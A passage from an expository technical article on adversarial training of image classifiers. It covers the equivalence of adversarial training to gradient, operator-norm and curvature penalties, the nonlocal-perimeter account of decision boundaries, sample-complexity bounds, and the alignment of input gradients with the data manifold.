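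If ε is 1 or more, the worst-case margin is at most (1 − ε)‖w‖, which is never positive, so no weight vector does better than w = (0, 0), which ignores the input. Ribeiro and colleagues show that for regression in general, zero weights are optimal exactly when ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where the rows of X are the training inputs and y lists their labels. For the two data points, this threshold is also 1.

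In the regression version of the example, the best weights are (1, 0) for every ε between 0 and 1, and they jump to (0, 0) as ε passes 1. Ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖² to the squared error, instead shrinks the first weight gradually, to 1/(1 + λ). Ribeiro and colleagues prove more generally that when a linear model has more parameters than training examples, adversarial training with any budget up to a certain threshold selects, from the weight vectors that fit the training data perfectly, the one with the smallest dual norm. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) had already reported this result. Ridge regression and the lasso, which penalises the ℓ1 norm of the weights, only approach such a minimum-norm solution as their penalties go to zero. So adversarial training with a small budget does not increase the training error of a linear model with more parameters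 than examples.

### In what sense the penalty is "equivalent" to regularisation

An ordinary regulariser is a separate term that depends only on the parameters. The exact linear formulas have the norm inside the loss, and expanding the squared error shows why that matters:

(|r| + ε‖w‖\*)² = r² + 2ε|r| ‖w‖\* + ε²‖w‖\*²

Here r is the error y − w·x. The middle term makes the penalty stronger on examples that the model fits badly, so the penalty's overall strength changes during training. For data from a single Gaussian distribution, Sabelli (2026) shows in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* that, up to constant factors, adversarial training by stochastic gradient descent follows the same course as ordinary least squares with an adaptive learning rate and an adaptive ridge penalty. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression whose penalty strength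 is set by an equation involving both ε and the data.

For regression, adversarial training can very closely resemble familiar methods. When Ribeiro and colleagues varied the budget on a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, ℓ∞ adversarial training produced almost the same sequence of coefficients as the lasso. They also prove that the two methods coincide under certain conditions, including centred inputs, positive outputs and sufficiently small weights.

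Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, analysed linear classifiers on Gaussian data with very many dimensions and examples, where the errors have exact formulas. They added an ℓ2 penalty to adversarial training and tuned its strength to minimise the clean error. The clean error still depended on the training budget ε, so ε has effects that no setting of the ℓ2 penalty can reproduce.

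A short calculation explains these effects. With the exponential loss e^(−m), where m is the margin, subtracting ε‖w‖\* from every margin multiplies every example's loss by the same factor. The logarithm of the adversarial objective is then the logarithm of the clean objective plus a separate penalty, ε‖w‖\*. Classifiers normally use the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which does not factor this way. For two examples with margins of 1 and 4, the logistic loss is about 15 times as sensitive to a change in the first margin as in the second. If the attack lowers both margins by 3, the ratio falls to about 3. With the logistic loss, adversarial training therefore changes how much each example counts, as well as penalising the weights.

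For small attack budgets, Tanner and colleagues derive an explicit substitute for the attacked loss, the clean loss plus multiples of the weight norm and its square, and find that it reproduces the learning curves qualitatively. For any two-class classifier, *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) describes the regulariser as a nonlocal length of the decision boundary. Adversarial training is equivalent to regularisation in a weak sense, because the attacked loss always exceeds the clean loss by some amount, which can be called a penalty. The stronger claim that this amount is a fixed function of the parameters holds only in special cases.

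### How far the gradient penalty goes in deep networks

If the first-order formula captures most of what adversarial training does, then penalising the gradient on clean images should produce most of the robustness. Early attempts did much worse than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, got a different result with a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on ImageNet. They penalised the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, the right dual norm for ℓ∞ attacks, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack:

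| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust, ε = 1/255 | Robust, ε = 2/255 | Robust, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial (three-step PGD at 4/255) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, training with the penalty alone reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, without using any perturbed images. The gap between the two methods widens at larger perturbation budgets, as one would expect from a linear approximation. The comparison may slightly favour the penalty at the two smaller budgets, because the adversarial training targeted 4/255.

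The result depends on the network's activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared a ResNet-50, an older design that uses ReLUs, with a copy that uses smooth activation functions instead. With the gradient penalty, the smooth copy reached almost the same clean and robust accuracy as it did with adversarial training. In the ReLU version, clean accuracy dropped sharply and robust accuracy barely rose. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region and jumps at the border, so it can be small at the image itself but large a short distance away.

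*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) gives a rough idea of where the linear approximation stops being adequate. Johnson and Rim trained ReLU networks on MNIST and penalised the response along a few sensitive directions, computed from the weights and the pattern of active neurons. The networks matched forty-step PGD training for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's norm, and three-step PGD training up to 2%. They fell behind at larger perturbations, which Johnson and Rim attribute to the perturbations leaving the linear region around the image.

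### The operator-norm theorem

The loss gradient combines the sensitivities of all the outputs into one vector. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) instead considers the whole Jacobian J(x), the matrix that gives the sensitivity of each logit (raw class score) to each input coordinate. The (p, q) operator norm of J is the largest change in the logits, measured in ℓq, that an input change of ℓp length 1 can cause in the linearised network. When p and q are both 2, this norm is the largest singular value of J.

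The standard way to find the largest singular value is the power method:

1. Start with a random input direction v.
2. Multiply v by J to get the change it causes in the logits.
3. Multiply the result by the transpose of J, which gives a new input direction.
4. Rescale to length 1 and repeat from step 2.

Each round increases v's component along the most-stretched direction relative to its other components, until v lines up with that direction. PGD performs nearly the same operations. The forward pass computes the change in the logits, the backward pass multiplies by the transpose of J, and the projection limits the length of the perturbation.

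Roth and colleagues prove that the match is exact under four conditions:

- The network is piecewise linear, and the whole ball of radius ε around the training point lies inside one linear region, so J is constant there.
- The step size of PGD goes to infinity, so that each step replaces the old perturbation instead of adding to it.
- The attack maximises the ℓq distance between the clean and the perturbed logits.
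- The norms p and q are each 1, 2 or ∞.

Adversarial training that adds such an attack to the clean loss is then the same as penalising the operator norm of J at each training point, as computed by the power method. For some choices of p and q, including ℓ∞ perturbations with an ℓ2 distance between logits, computing the true operator norm is NP-hard. In those cases the theorem equates two search procedures, neither of which is certain to find the maximum.

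Practical adversarial training does not meet the conditions. Mądry and colleagues used small steps, and their attack maximised the cross-entropy loss, which favours the direction in logit space given by the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct class. An operator-norm penalty instead covers the worst direction in logit space, whichever class it favours.

Experiments by Roth and colleagues suggest that the match is nevertheless good. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, choosing penalty strengths that gave the regularised networks the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty both strongly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian, and the resulting networks were equally robust to PGD. Both networks were also close to linear over the whole perturbation budget used in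 training, which is wider than a single linear region, so the first condition may be stricter than necessary. A global penalty on each layer's weight matrix had almost no effect on the Jacobian or on robustness. Roth and colleagues used ten attack steps by default and found that more steps did not change the conclusions, but they did not use the stronger ensemble attacks that are now standard.

They also argue that a penalty on a single gradient cannot protect well against iterative attacks, because it corresponds to only one round of the power method. The ImageNet results make this doubtful as a general rule. The two networks in the ResNet-50 comparison had the same penalty and differed only in their activation function, which suggests that the main obstacle is a lack of smoothness.

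### Curvature

The next term in the expansion of the loss is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) took a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples. The Hessian's eigenvalues fell steeply.

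The lower curvature also reduces what an attacker gains from taking more steps, because when the loss is nearly linear, the first step already points in almost the best direction. At a budget of 4/255, the original network had an accuracy of 38.0% against the one-step method and 0.2% against twenty steps of PGD. After adversarial fine-tuning, these accuracies were 61.0% and 56.9%.

A bound makes the role of curvature precise. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x, ν the largest eigenvalue of H, and c the amount by which the loss must rise before the classification changes. If the loss is quadratic near x, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation r that fools the classifier satisfies

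‖r‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the guaranteed distance is close to 1 when the curvature ν is negligible, but falls to 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.33 at ν = 12. A gradient penalty alone can therefore leave a network vulnerable if the loss curves upwards just beyond the training point.

To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised it directly. Their regulariser, CURE, compares the gradient at x with the gradient a short distance h away along a direction z:

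‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose z from the signs of the gradient because the loss tends to curve most in roughly that direction. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 reached a robust accuracy of 36.3% with CURE and 43.7% with adversarial training. A larger WideResNet reached 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training. A gradient-free attack was no more successful than PGD against the larger network, so CURE probably did not merely hide the gradient from the attacker. They suggest that the remaining gap is due to higher-order effects or imperfect tuning.

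CURE penalises changes in the gradient and not its size, but low curvature also limits the gradient's size because the loss cannot go below zero. If the curvature stays below ν over a distance ‖g‖/ν against the gradient, moving that distance lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/2ν. This decrease cannot exceed L(x), so ‖g‖ is at most √(2νL(x)). A network that fits its training data closely with low curvature must therefore also have small gradients there.

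### Why an isotropic penalty can favour the manifold

None of these penalties contains information about where the data manifold lies. They are isotropic, or at least come from a perturbation budget that does not distinguish between directions on and off the manifold. They depend on the data only because training evaluates them at data points.

| Penalty | Directions covered | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
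| Manifold regularisation (Belkin's second penalty) | Along the manifold only | At data points, labelled or not |
| Norm of the loss gradient | All | At training points |
| Operator norm of the Jacobian | All, through the most sensitive one | At training points |
| Curvature | All (CURE samples one per image) | At training points |
| Weight decay | All | On the weights, without reference to data |
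| What the geometric account needs | Mainly off the manifold | On and around the manifold |

The first and last rows are nearly opposites. In the two-point example, a penalty on variation along the manifold shrinks only the first weight. If it changes w from (1, 3) to (0.5, 3), the distance from the data to the boundary falls from 0.32 to 0.16, so the classifier becomes easier to fool. Only Belkin's other penalty, on overall complexity, would reduce the second weight.

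An isotropic penalty can still act mainly off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues split the squared ℓ2 penalty into its on-manifold and off-manifold parts:

‖∇f‖² = ‖P∇f‖² + ‖(I − P)∇f‖²

If the data lie exactly on the manifold, only the first part of the penalty conflicts with the clean loss. When the gradient points in a random direction, the second part makes up almost all of the penalty, because nearly all directions lead off the manifold.

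Exact results from the linear model of Tanner and colleagues support this argument. A large enough training budget completely removes the damage from an attack concentrated on directions irrelevant to the true labels, but some trade-off between clean and robust accuracy remains when the attack targets relevant directions. If all features have the same variance and are equally exposed to attack, the benefit of adversarial training vanishes as the number of examples grows. The penalty therefore needs data with some directional structure to have a lasting effect.

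The penalty is evaluated at training points, which also limits where it has an effect. Roth and colleagues measured how much noise it takes to change which neurons are active. Adversarial training made these activation patterns more stable around test images but had no effect around points drawn at random from the input space. Even near the data, the effect does not carry over fully from training images to test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that their networks' gradient norms differed strikingly between the two, and suggest that gradients may tend to revert to their initial behaviour away from the training set.

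Whether the penalty removes off-manifold sensitivity also depends on the norm. With an ℓ2 penalty, the weights of a linear model end up in the span of the training data, so if the data lie in a flat subspace, off-manifold sensitivity disappears. An ℓ∞ budget leads to an ℓ1 penalty, which does not split into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. Suppose the two data points are (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1, so the manifold is the line through them. Among the weights that fit both labels exactly, (0.4, 0.2) has the smallest ℓ2 norm and lies along the manifold, while (0.5, 0) has the smallest ℓ1 norm. By a theorem like that of Ribeiro and colleagues, regression with a small ℓ∞ budget gives the second solution, and a fifth of its squared gradient is off the manifold. Most CIFAR-10 experiments use ℓ∞ budgets, so their penalty would not guarantee gradients that follow the manifold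 even if the model were linear.

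## What does adversarial training do to the decision boundary?

Gradient and curvature penalties only approximate adversarial training. For a two-class classifier that can divide the input space in any way, the adversarial training objective is exactly the ordinary error plus the share of the data that is correctly classified but lies within ε of the decision boundary.

### Counting the points near the boundary

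Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, proved this for the simplest loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let A be the set of inputs that the classifier labels 1, so that everything outside A gets the label 0. Under attack, a data point counts as an error in two cases:

- The classifier already gets the point wrong, and an attack can't make that any worse.
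- The classifier gets the point right, but the other side of the boundary is less than ε away, so an attack can push the point across.

Adding up the two cases gives

adversarial risk = ordinary risk + ε · Per_ε(A)

where ε · Per_ε(A) is the share of the data in two strips of width ε: points labelled 0 just outside A, and points labelled 1 just inside it. Bungert and colleagues call Per_ε a nonlocal perimeter. It resembles a perimeter because the content of a thin strip divided by its width approximates the strip's length, and it is nonlocal because it depends on data up to ε away from the boundary.

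For example, take 10,000 data points spread evenly over a square of side 1, each labelled 0 or 1 by a coin toss. All data to the left of the square are labelled 0 and all data to the right are labelled 1, so the boundary has to cross the square from top to bottom. Every such boundary gets about half of the 10,000 points wrong, so ordinary training does not favour any one of them.

Now let ε be 0.01. A straight vertical boundary has about 100 points in the strip on each side, and the classifier gets about 50 on each side right. An attack turns those 100 correct points into errors, which is 1% of the points in the square. Dividing by ε gives a perimeter of 1, the length of the line. With a zigzag boundary twice as long, whose teeth are much larger than ε, an attack turns about 200 points into errors, so the perimeter is about 2.

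The data determine the weights in this perimeter. A boundary through an empty region exposes no points, so it adds nothing to the perimeter, however long it is. Morris and colleagues use the fact that if A is optimal, the union of all balls of radius ε that fit inside A is optimal too, so the classifier also gains nothing from spikes too thin to hold such a ball.

The identity holds for any distance and any data distribution, including a finite training set. The choice of distance changes the shape of the strips. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the strip along a flat boundary is ε‖n‖₁ thick, where n is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. This thickness is ε if n points along a coordinate axis and √d · ε (about 55ε for CIFAR-10) if n points along a diagonal. Training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore favours boundaries for which n points along a coordinate axis, much as the corresponding gradient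 penalty favours gradients with few large entries.

### The limit of a small budget

As ε shrinks, the perimeter term becomes negligible next to the ordinary risk, so one would expect the optimal classifier to approach a Bayes classifier. The perimeter still matters if several Bayes classifiers tie, as they do in the coin-toss square. Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, identified the limit of the perimeter. Let ρ₀ and ρ₁ be the densities of the two classes, scaled by how common each class is. If both are continuous, the limit is

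Per(A) = ∫ (ρ₀ + ρ₁) dS, taken over the boundary of A

This is the boundary's length (or area, in higher dimensions), weighted by the total density of the data. Among equally accurate classifiers, adversarial training with a vanishing budget selects one with the smallest weighted length. In the square, any vertical line achieves this minimum.

The selection result depends on a smoothness condition, which holds if the densities are continuous and the shortest boundary is smooth. A one-dimensional example from Bungert and Stinson, in which the densities jump, shows why the condition is necessary:

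| Interval | Density of class 0 | Density of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 3/16 | 0 |
| −1 to 1 | 2/16 | 2/16 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 5/16 |

Any threshold between −1 and 1 is equally accurate. The limiting perimeter is 3/16 for a threshold at −1 and 4/16 for the others, so −1 is the best threshold by the limit formula. But at a small positive ε, a threshold at −1 exposes 5ε/16 of the data, while a threshold at 0 exposes only 4ε/16. To reach the lower perimeter of 3/16, the threshold would have to move left by ε, and the extra ordinary error would outweigh the saving. Adversarial training therefore never settles at −1 in this example.

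### Curvature flow

García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, earlier studied how the optimal boundary moves as the budget ε grows. They treated ε as time, started from the Bayes classifier at ε = 0, and derived an equation for the boundary's motion. In one dimension, they proved that this equation gives the best classifier for small ε. In higher dimensions, the equation resembles mean curvature flow, in which each point of a surface moves towards the inside of its bend at a speed equal to the curvature there. A circle shrinks under this flow, and small wiggles flatten quickly because they bend sharply.

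Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, made the connection rigorous in any dimension, but for a modified training scheme:

1. Start from the Bayes classifier.
2. Relabel all the data according to the current classifier.
3. Weight each point by its distance from the current boundary, divided by ε.
4. Find the set that minimises the weighted error plus Per_ε, and make it the new classifier.
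5. Repeat from step 2.

As ε shrinks, the boundary's inward speed approaches

V = H − ∇log ρ · ν

where H is the curvature, ρ is the total density of the data and ν is the unit vector pointing into A. The first term straightens the boundary. The second moves it towards regions with less data.

The weights in step 3 are essential. Moving a smooth, curved boundary by a small distance s can shorten it by an amount proportional to s. Without the weights, the relabelled data would add an error proportional to s/ε, which outweighs the benefit of shortening when ε is small, so the boundary would never move. With the weights, the added error is proportional to s²/ε, which is smaller than the benefit if s is small enough.

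Time in these results is the attack budget or the number of relabelling rounds, not the number of training epochs, so the flow does not describe how gradient descent moves a network's boundary during training.

### How far the boundary can move from the Bayes boundary

For budgets above zero, the natural question is how much the optimal boundary can differ from the Bayes boundary. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, had a bound of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which is nearly useless in high dimensions. With ε = 0.03 and d = 10, and ignoring constants, it gives 0.75. In October 2026, Morris and colleagues replaced it with bounds whose exponents do not depend on the dimension:

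- **Order √ε** if the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz, which means that it may have corners but no infinitely sharp cusps.
- **Order ε** if the Bayes boundary is smooth enough that its direction changes at a bounded rate. For ℓ∞ attacks, the matching condition also allows some shapes with flat sides, such as a cube.

Both bounds limit the largest gap between the two classifiers' regions in a bounded part of the input space. They require that some data occur everywhere, that the densities vary smoothly near the Bayes boundary, and that one class becomes more common than the other at a steady rate with distance from that boundary.

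The proof works by cutting pieces out of the classifier. Suppose that the optimal region A sticks out into the territory of class 0, and that its farthest point is a distance D beyond the Bayes boundary. Remove a ball of radius r near that tip, so that the classifier now assigns the ball to class 0. This has two effects:

- The ordinary error falls, because class 0 is more common there. The gain per unit of volume is at least proportional to D.
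- The hole has a boundary of its own, which exposes more points to attack. A layer of thickness ε makes up a share of about dε/r of a ball in d dimensions, so the cost per unit of volume is proportional to dε/r.

A has the lowest possible adversarial risk, so switching to the new classifier cannot remove more adversarial risk than it adds. D is therefore at most a constant times dε/r, and the boundary cannot cross the ball.

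The two bounds differ because the size of the ball that fits on class 0's side depends on the boundary's shape. Near a corner, the ball's radius can be at most about D, so D² is at most of order dε. Along a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed radius fits, so D is at most of order dε.

The √ε rate is probably the best possible, as a right-angled corner illustrates. Rounding off the corner at scale r shortens the boundary by about r, which lowers the adversarial risk by about εr. It also misclassifies an area of about r², where the density difference is about r, which raises the ordinary risk by about r³. These two effects balance when r is about √ε.

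These bounds imply that adversarial training reduces accuracy only slightly. The two classes are almost equally common near the Bayes boundary, so moving a smooth boundary by D raises the ordinary error only by order D², or ε². Morris and colleagues contrast this with known impossibility results for linear classifiers and conclude that flexible classifiers can be both robust and accurate.

For images, though, the constants may be too large for the bound to be useful. In the smooth case, the constant is proportional to d. With 3,072 dimensions and a budget ε of 8/255, dε is about 96, but no two images are more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the remaining constant is below about 0.01.

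### What changes if the data lie on a thin manifold

All of these limit theorems and bounds assume that the data have positive density throughout a full-dimensional region. Such a region has no off-manifold directions, so the results can't show that adversarial training suppresses off-manifold sensitivity. They also exclude data on a thin manifold, where a tie-breaking rule would matter most because two classifiers that agree on the manifold are equally accurate however much they differ elsewhere.

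The exact identity does apply to data on a manifold, and it supports the geometric thesis more directly. Suppose the data lie evenly along a line in the plane, and a straight boundary crosses that line at an angle θ. A point at distance t from the crossing is t · sin θ from the boundary, so an ℓ2 attack of size ε can push every point with t < ε/sin θ across it. The perimeter is therefore proportional to 1/sin θ, and is smallest when the boundary is perpendicular to the line. The tilted classifier w = (1, 3) from the two-point example has θ ≈ 18°, which exposes 3.2 times as many points as a perpendicular boundary.

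A boundary that runs alongside the data at a distance of less than ε, as in the dimpled manifold model, is even worse, because a perturbation smaller than ε can move any point it passes to the other side. The perimeter thus penalises both the shape that Tanay and Griffin blamed for adversarial examples and the one that Shamir and colleagues blamed. It does not restrict the boundary more than ε away from the data.

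This calculation assumes that the training data cover the whole line. With a finite training set, a sufficiently flexible classifier can reach zero adversarial training error by correctly labelling a ball of radius ε around each example, as long as examples of opposite classes are at least 2ε apart. The perimeter for the training set is then zero, and the boundary can take any shape in the gaps between the balls.

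### How many training examples the theorems need

Closing these gaps without restricting the classifier requires extremely dense data. In the finite-sample theorem of Morris and colleagues, only the sampled points have labels, so an attack can only move one sample to the position of another. Unless the samples fill every small ball in the region, the attack has no position to move a sample to. The theorem requires about ε^(−Cd) examples, with C between 1.5 and 3 depending on the smoothness of the boundary and the accuracy required.

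*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) avoids the exponent d by restricting the classifier to two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay. As the number of examples and neurons grows and the budget shrinks, the best network approaches a Bayes classifier that minimises the average dual norm of the input gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity. The numbers below ignore constants and logarithms.

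| Result | Classifier | Examples needed | With d = 10, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bungert and Stinson: the perimeter counted on samples approaches the weighted length | Any labelling of the samples | More than ε^(−d) | 10¹⁵ |
| Morris and colleagues: boundary within order √ε | Any labelling of the samples | ε^(−1.5d) | 10²³ |
| Morris and colleagues: boundary within order ε | Any labelling of the samples | Slightly more than ε^(−2d) | 10³⁰ |
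| Lunk and colleagues: selection among Bayes classifiers | Two-layer ReLU networks | More than ε^(−2) | 10³ |

Ten dimensions is very few for images, yet the second and third rows already require far more examples than any real dataset has. Morris and colleagues expect about ε^(−d) examples to be enough in the smooth case and attribute the excess to their proof technique, but 10¹⁵ examples would still be too many to collect. Their finite-sample theorem also requires both classes to occur everywhere in the region. Bungert and Stinson had called this "an unreasonable constraint" for classification, since it means the classes are mixed throughout.

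The result for networks is closer to practice, but it concerns the best possible network, which gradient descent may not find. Its objective matches adversarial training exactly only for certain losses, although Lunk and colleagues found that the two objectives gave very similar results on CIFAR-10. The network converges only on average over the region, so it could still make large errors in small parts of it. The theorem also requires (log n)^(3/2)/(ε√n) to approach zero, where n is the number of examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a budget ε of 8/255, this ratio is about 5.

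### Balls around samples and the tube around the manifold

A low-dimensional manifold needs fewer samples than a full-dimensional region, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that adversarial training can still leave most of the tube of radius ε around it uncovered, because training checks only the balls of radius ε around the examples. For n examples on a k-dimensional manifold M in d dimensions, they prove that the balls cover a share of the tube of at most order

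(2π/(d − k))^(k/2) · ε^k · n / vol(M)

which goes to zero as the number of off-manifold directions, d − k, increases.

The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional tube's volume lies close to its outer surface. A point there is nearly ε away from the manifold, so the ε-ball around a training example contains it only if the example lies almost directly beneath it. With about 3,050 off-manifold directions, as CIFAR-10 might have, the example typically has to be within 0.02ε to 0.03ε of the spot directly beneath the point, measured along the manifold. For a flat two-dimensional manifold with examples on a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the manifold itself, the bound on the share of the tube they cover is π/d, or about 3% in 100 dimensions and 0.6% in 500.

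Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Take two parallel flat manifolds, one for each class, at a distance of 2 from each other. The largest balls that don't overlap between classes have a radius of 1. Consider a point that is ε away from its own manifold, and let δ be the distance along the manifold to the nearest training example:

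- A ball of radius 1 covers the point if ε² + δ² ≤ 1, so δ can be at most √(1 − ε²).
- The nearest-neighbour classifier is correct if the example is closer than anything on the other manifold, which is 2 − ε away. So δ can be up to 2√(1 − ε).

The permitted spacing is 2/√(1 + ε) times as large for nearest neighbours, and the number of examples depends on the k-th power of the spacing. Ball-based training therefore needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples. With k = 20 and ε = 0.5, the ratio is about 18,000.

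This comparison assumes that the trained model may behave arbitrarily outside the balls, but real networks extend patterns from one training example to the next. In the two-point example, a linear classifier that is correct in both balls has a boundary upright enough to make it correct well beyond them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore also trained real networks on two parallel planes, using PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1, and tested them at the points farthest from the training examples. With 450 examples, whose balls covered both planes completely, attacks with budgets below 1 still succeeded, and the budget needed fell as the number of off-manifold directions grew. Denser samples of 1,682 and 6,498 examples helped, mostly when there were few off-manifold directions. Even with 6,498 examples, the network was less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450, which made no errors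 under the same attacks.

The nearest-neighbour classifier did less well on MNIST, where the samples are sparser relative to the manifold. It kept 78% accuracy on perturbations of size 0.5 that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%, but those perturbations targeted the network. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it but not the network.

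## Do the input gradients of adversarially trained networks follow the data manifold?

Adversarial training brings a network's input gradients much closer to the data manifold, although a large part of each gradient still points off it. The first evidence was that people could recognise objects in pictures of the gradients. Later work estimated the manifold and measured how much of the gradient lies along it.

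### Gradients that people can recognise

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks showed edges and other features of the object in the image, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. They also ran PGD with a much larger perturbation budget than the one used in training. The resulting images looked like noisy copies of the originals for ordinary networks, but often looked like members of another class for robust ones.

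Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that networks can have what they called "perceptually-aligned gradients" without adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added. Changing an image along the gradient of a smoothed ImageNet network, by an ℓ2 distance of 40 (about 0.1 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1), produced recognisable features of the target class. With more smoothing noise, the changed image tended to show a single object rather than parts of the object scattered across it.

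Tsipras and colleagues explain the effect without a manifold. They argue that people ignore the perturbations within the budget, so a network trained to ignore them becomes more like human vision. Looking at pictures of the gradients isn't enough to distinguish this explanation from the geometric one. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) measured the effect by comparing the gradient with the image, and found that the link with robustness is stronger for models that are closer to linear. However, this comparison uses only a single direction, the image, while the manifold's tangent space contains many.

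### How much of the gradient lies along the manifold

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, avoided the problem of finding the manifold by generating a dataset from a known one:

1. Train a variational autoencoder on MNIST. Its encoder compresses each digit to ten numbers, and its decoder turns any ten numbers back into an image.
2. Draw new sets of ten numbers at random and decode them into images of 32 by 32 pixels.
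3. Label the new images with a separate classifier, and discard most of those it is unsure about.
4. Differentiate the decoder with respect to each of the ten numbers. The ten resulting vectors span the tangent space at that image.

Every image in this dataset, MNIST32, lies exactly on a 10-dimensional manifold in a 1,024-dimensional space. Bordt and colleagues trained a small network on it and computed the gradient of the predicted class's raw score, ∇f. Their measure of alignment is the fraction of the gradient's length that lies in the tangent space:

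‖P∇f‖ / ‖∇f‖

A random vector in d dimensions has an expected fraction of about √(k/d) in a k-dimensional tangent space, which is 0.10 here. Squaring the fraction gives the on-manifold share of the squared gradient:

| MNIST32 | Fraction in tangent space | On-manifold share of squared gradient | Off-manifold share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 | 1% | 99% |
| Standard network | 0.31 | 10% | 90% |
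| Adversarially trained network (ℓ2) | 0.68 | 46% | 54% |

Adversarial training more than doubled the fraction of the squared gradient that lies on the manifold, but over half remained off it. The off-manifold total is large because it is spread over 1,014 directions. The adversarially trained network is still about nine times as sensitive in a typical direction on the manifold as in one off it, compared with about three times for the standard network.

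The measure also matches human judgement. Bordt and colleagues split MNIST32 gradients and similar explanations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts and asked participants which part looked more structured. In 600 comparisons, participants chose the on-manifold part 580 times and never chose the off-manifold part. However, a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, even though it has nothing to do with how the network classifies the image.

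Bordt and colleagues passed photographs and medical images through an autoencoder and trained the classifier on the reconstructions, which lie on the decoder's manifold. Adversarial training improved alignment on all four datasets they tested. These comparisons are less secure than the one on MNIST32. The CIFAR-10 manifold had 144 dimensions because the autoencoder encoded each image as 144 numbers, and the true manifold may have far fewer. For chest X-rays, they give the chance level as 0.20, but the dimensions they report, 7,168 out of 57,344, imply 0.35.

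Their work also suggests that alignment gets harder as the number of off-manifold directions grows. They enlarged the MNIST32 images to 256 by 256 pixels by interpolation, which kept the 10-dimensional manifold but put it in a space of 65,536 dimensions. A smaller fraction of the gradient then lay in the tangent space, and the same was true for every other explanation method they tried. They used a different network for the larger images, so the dimension may not be the only cause.

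### Alignment rises and then falls during ordinary training

At the start of training on MNIST32, the network's input gradients were no better aligned with the data manifold than random vectors. Alignment rose quickly in the first steps, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the decline. Some alignment also appeared when Bordt and colleagues trained on random labels, so a network can learn part of the manifold's shape from the images alone.

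The early rise fits Melamed and colleagues' finding that training on data from a flat manifold changes only the on-manifold part of the weights. The later decline may come from the manifold's curvature, if fitting one image adds weight in directions that lead off the manifold at another image.

Bordt and colleagues also proved that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that gradients align with the data manifold. In every dimension above one, there are data for which a classifier makes no test errors, yet its gradients are tangent to the manifold at about half of the points and perpendicular to it at the other half. In the plane, the data manifold is essentially the outline of a square with smoothed corners, and a vertical line through the middle separates the two classes. The gradient is horizontal everywhere, so it runs along the top and bottom sides and is perpendicular to the left and right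 sides.

This example also counts against the idea that robustness requires alignment, because robustness depends on a point's distance from the boundary as well as the direction of its gradient. The vertical line has the largest possible margin, and the two sides with entirely off-manifold gradients are the part of the data furthest from it.

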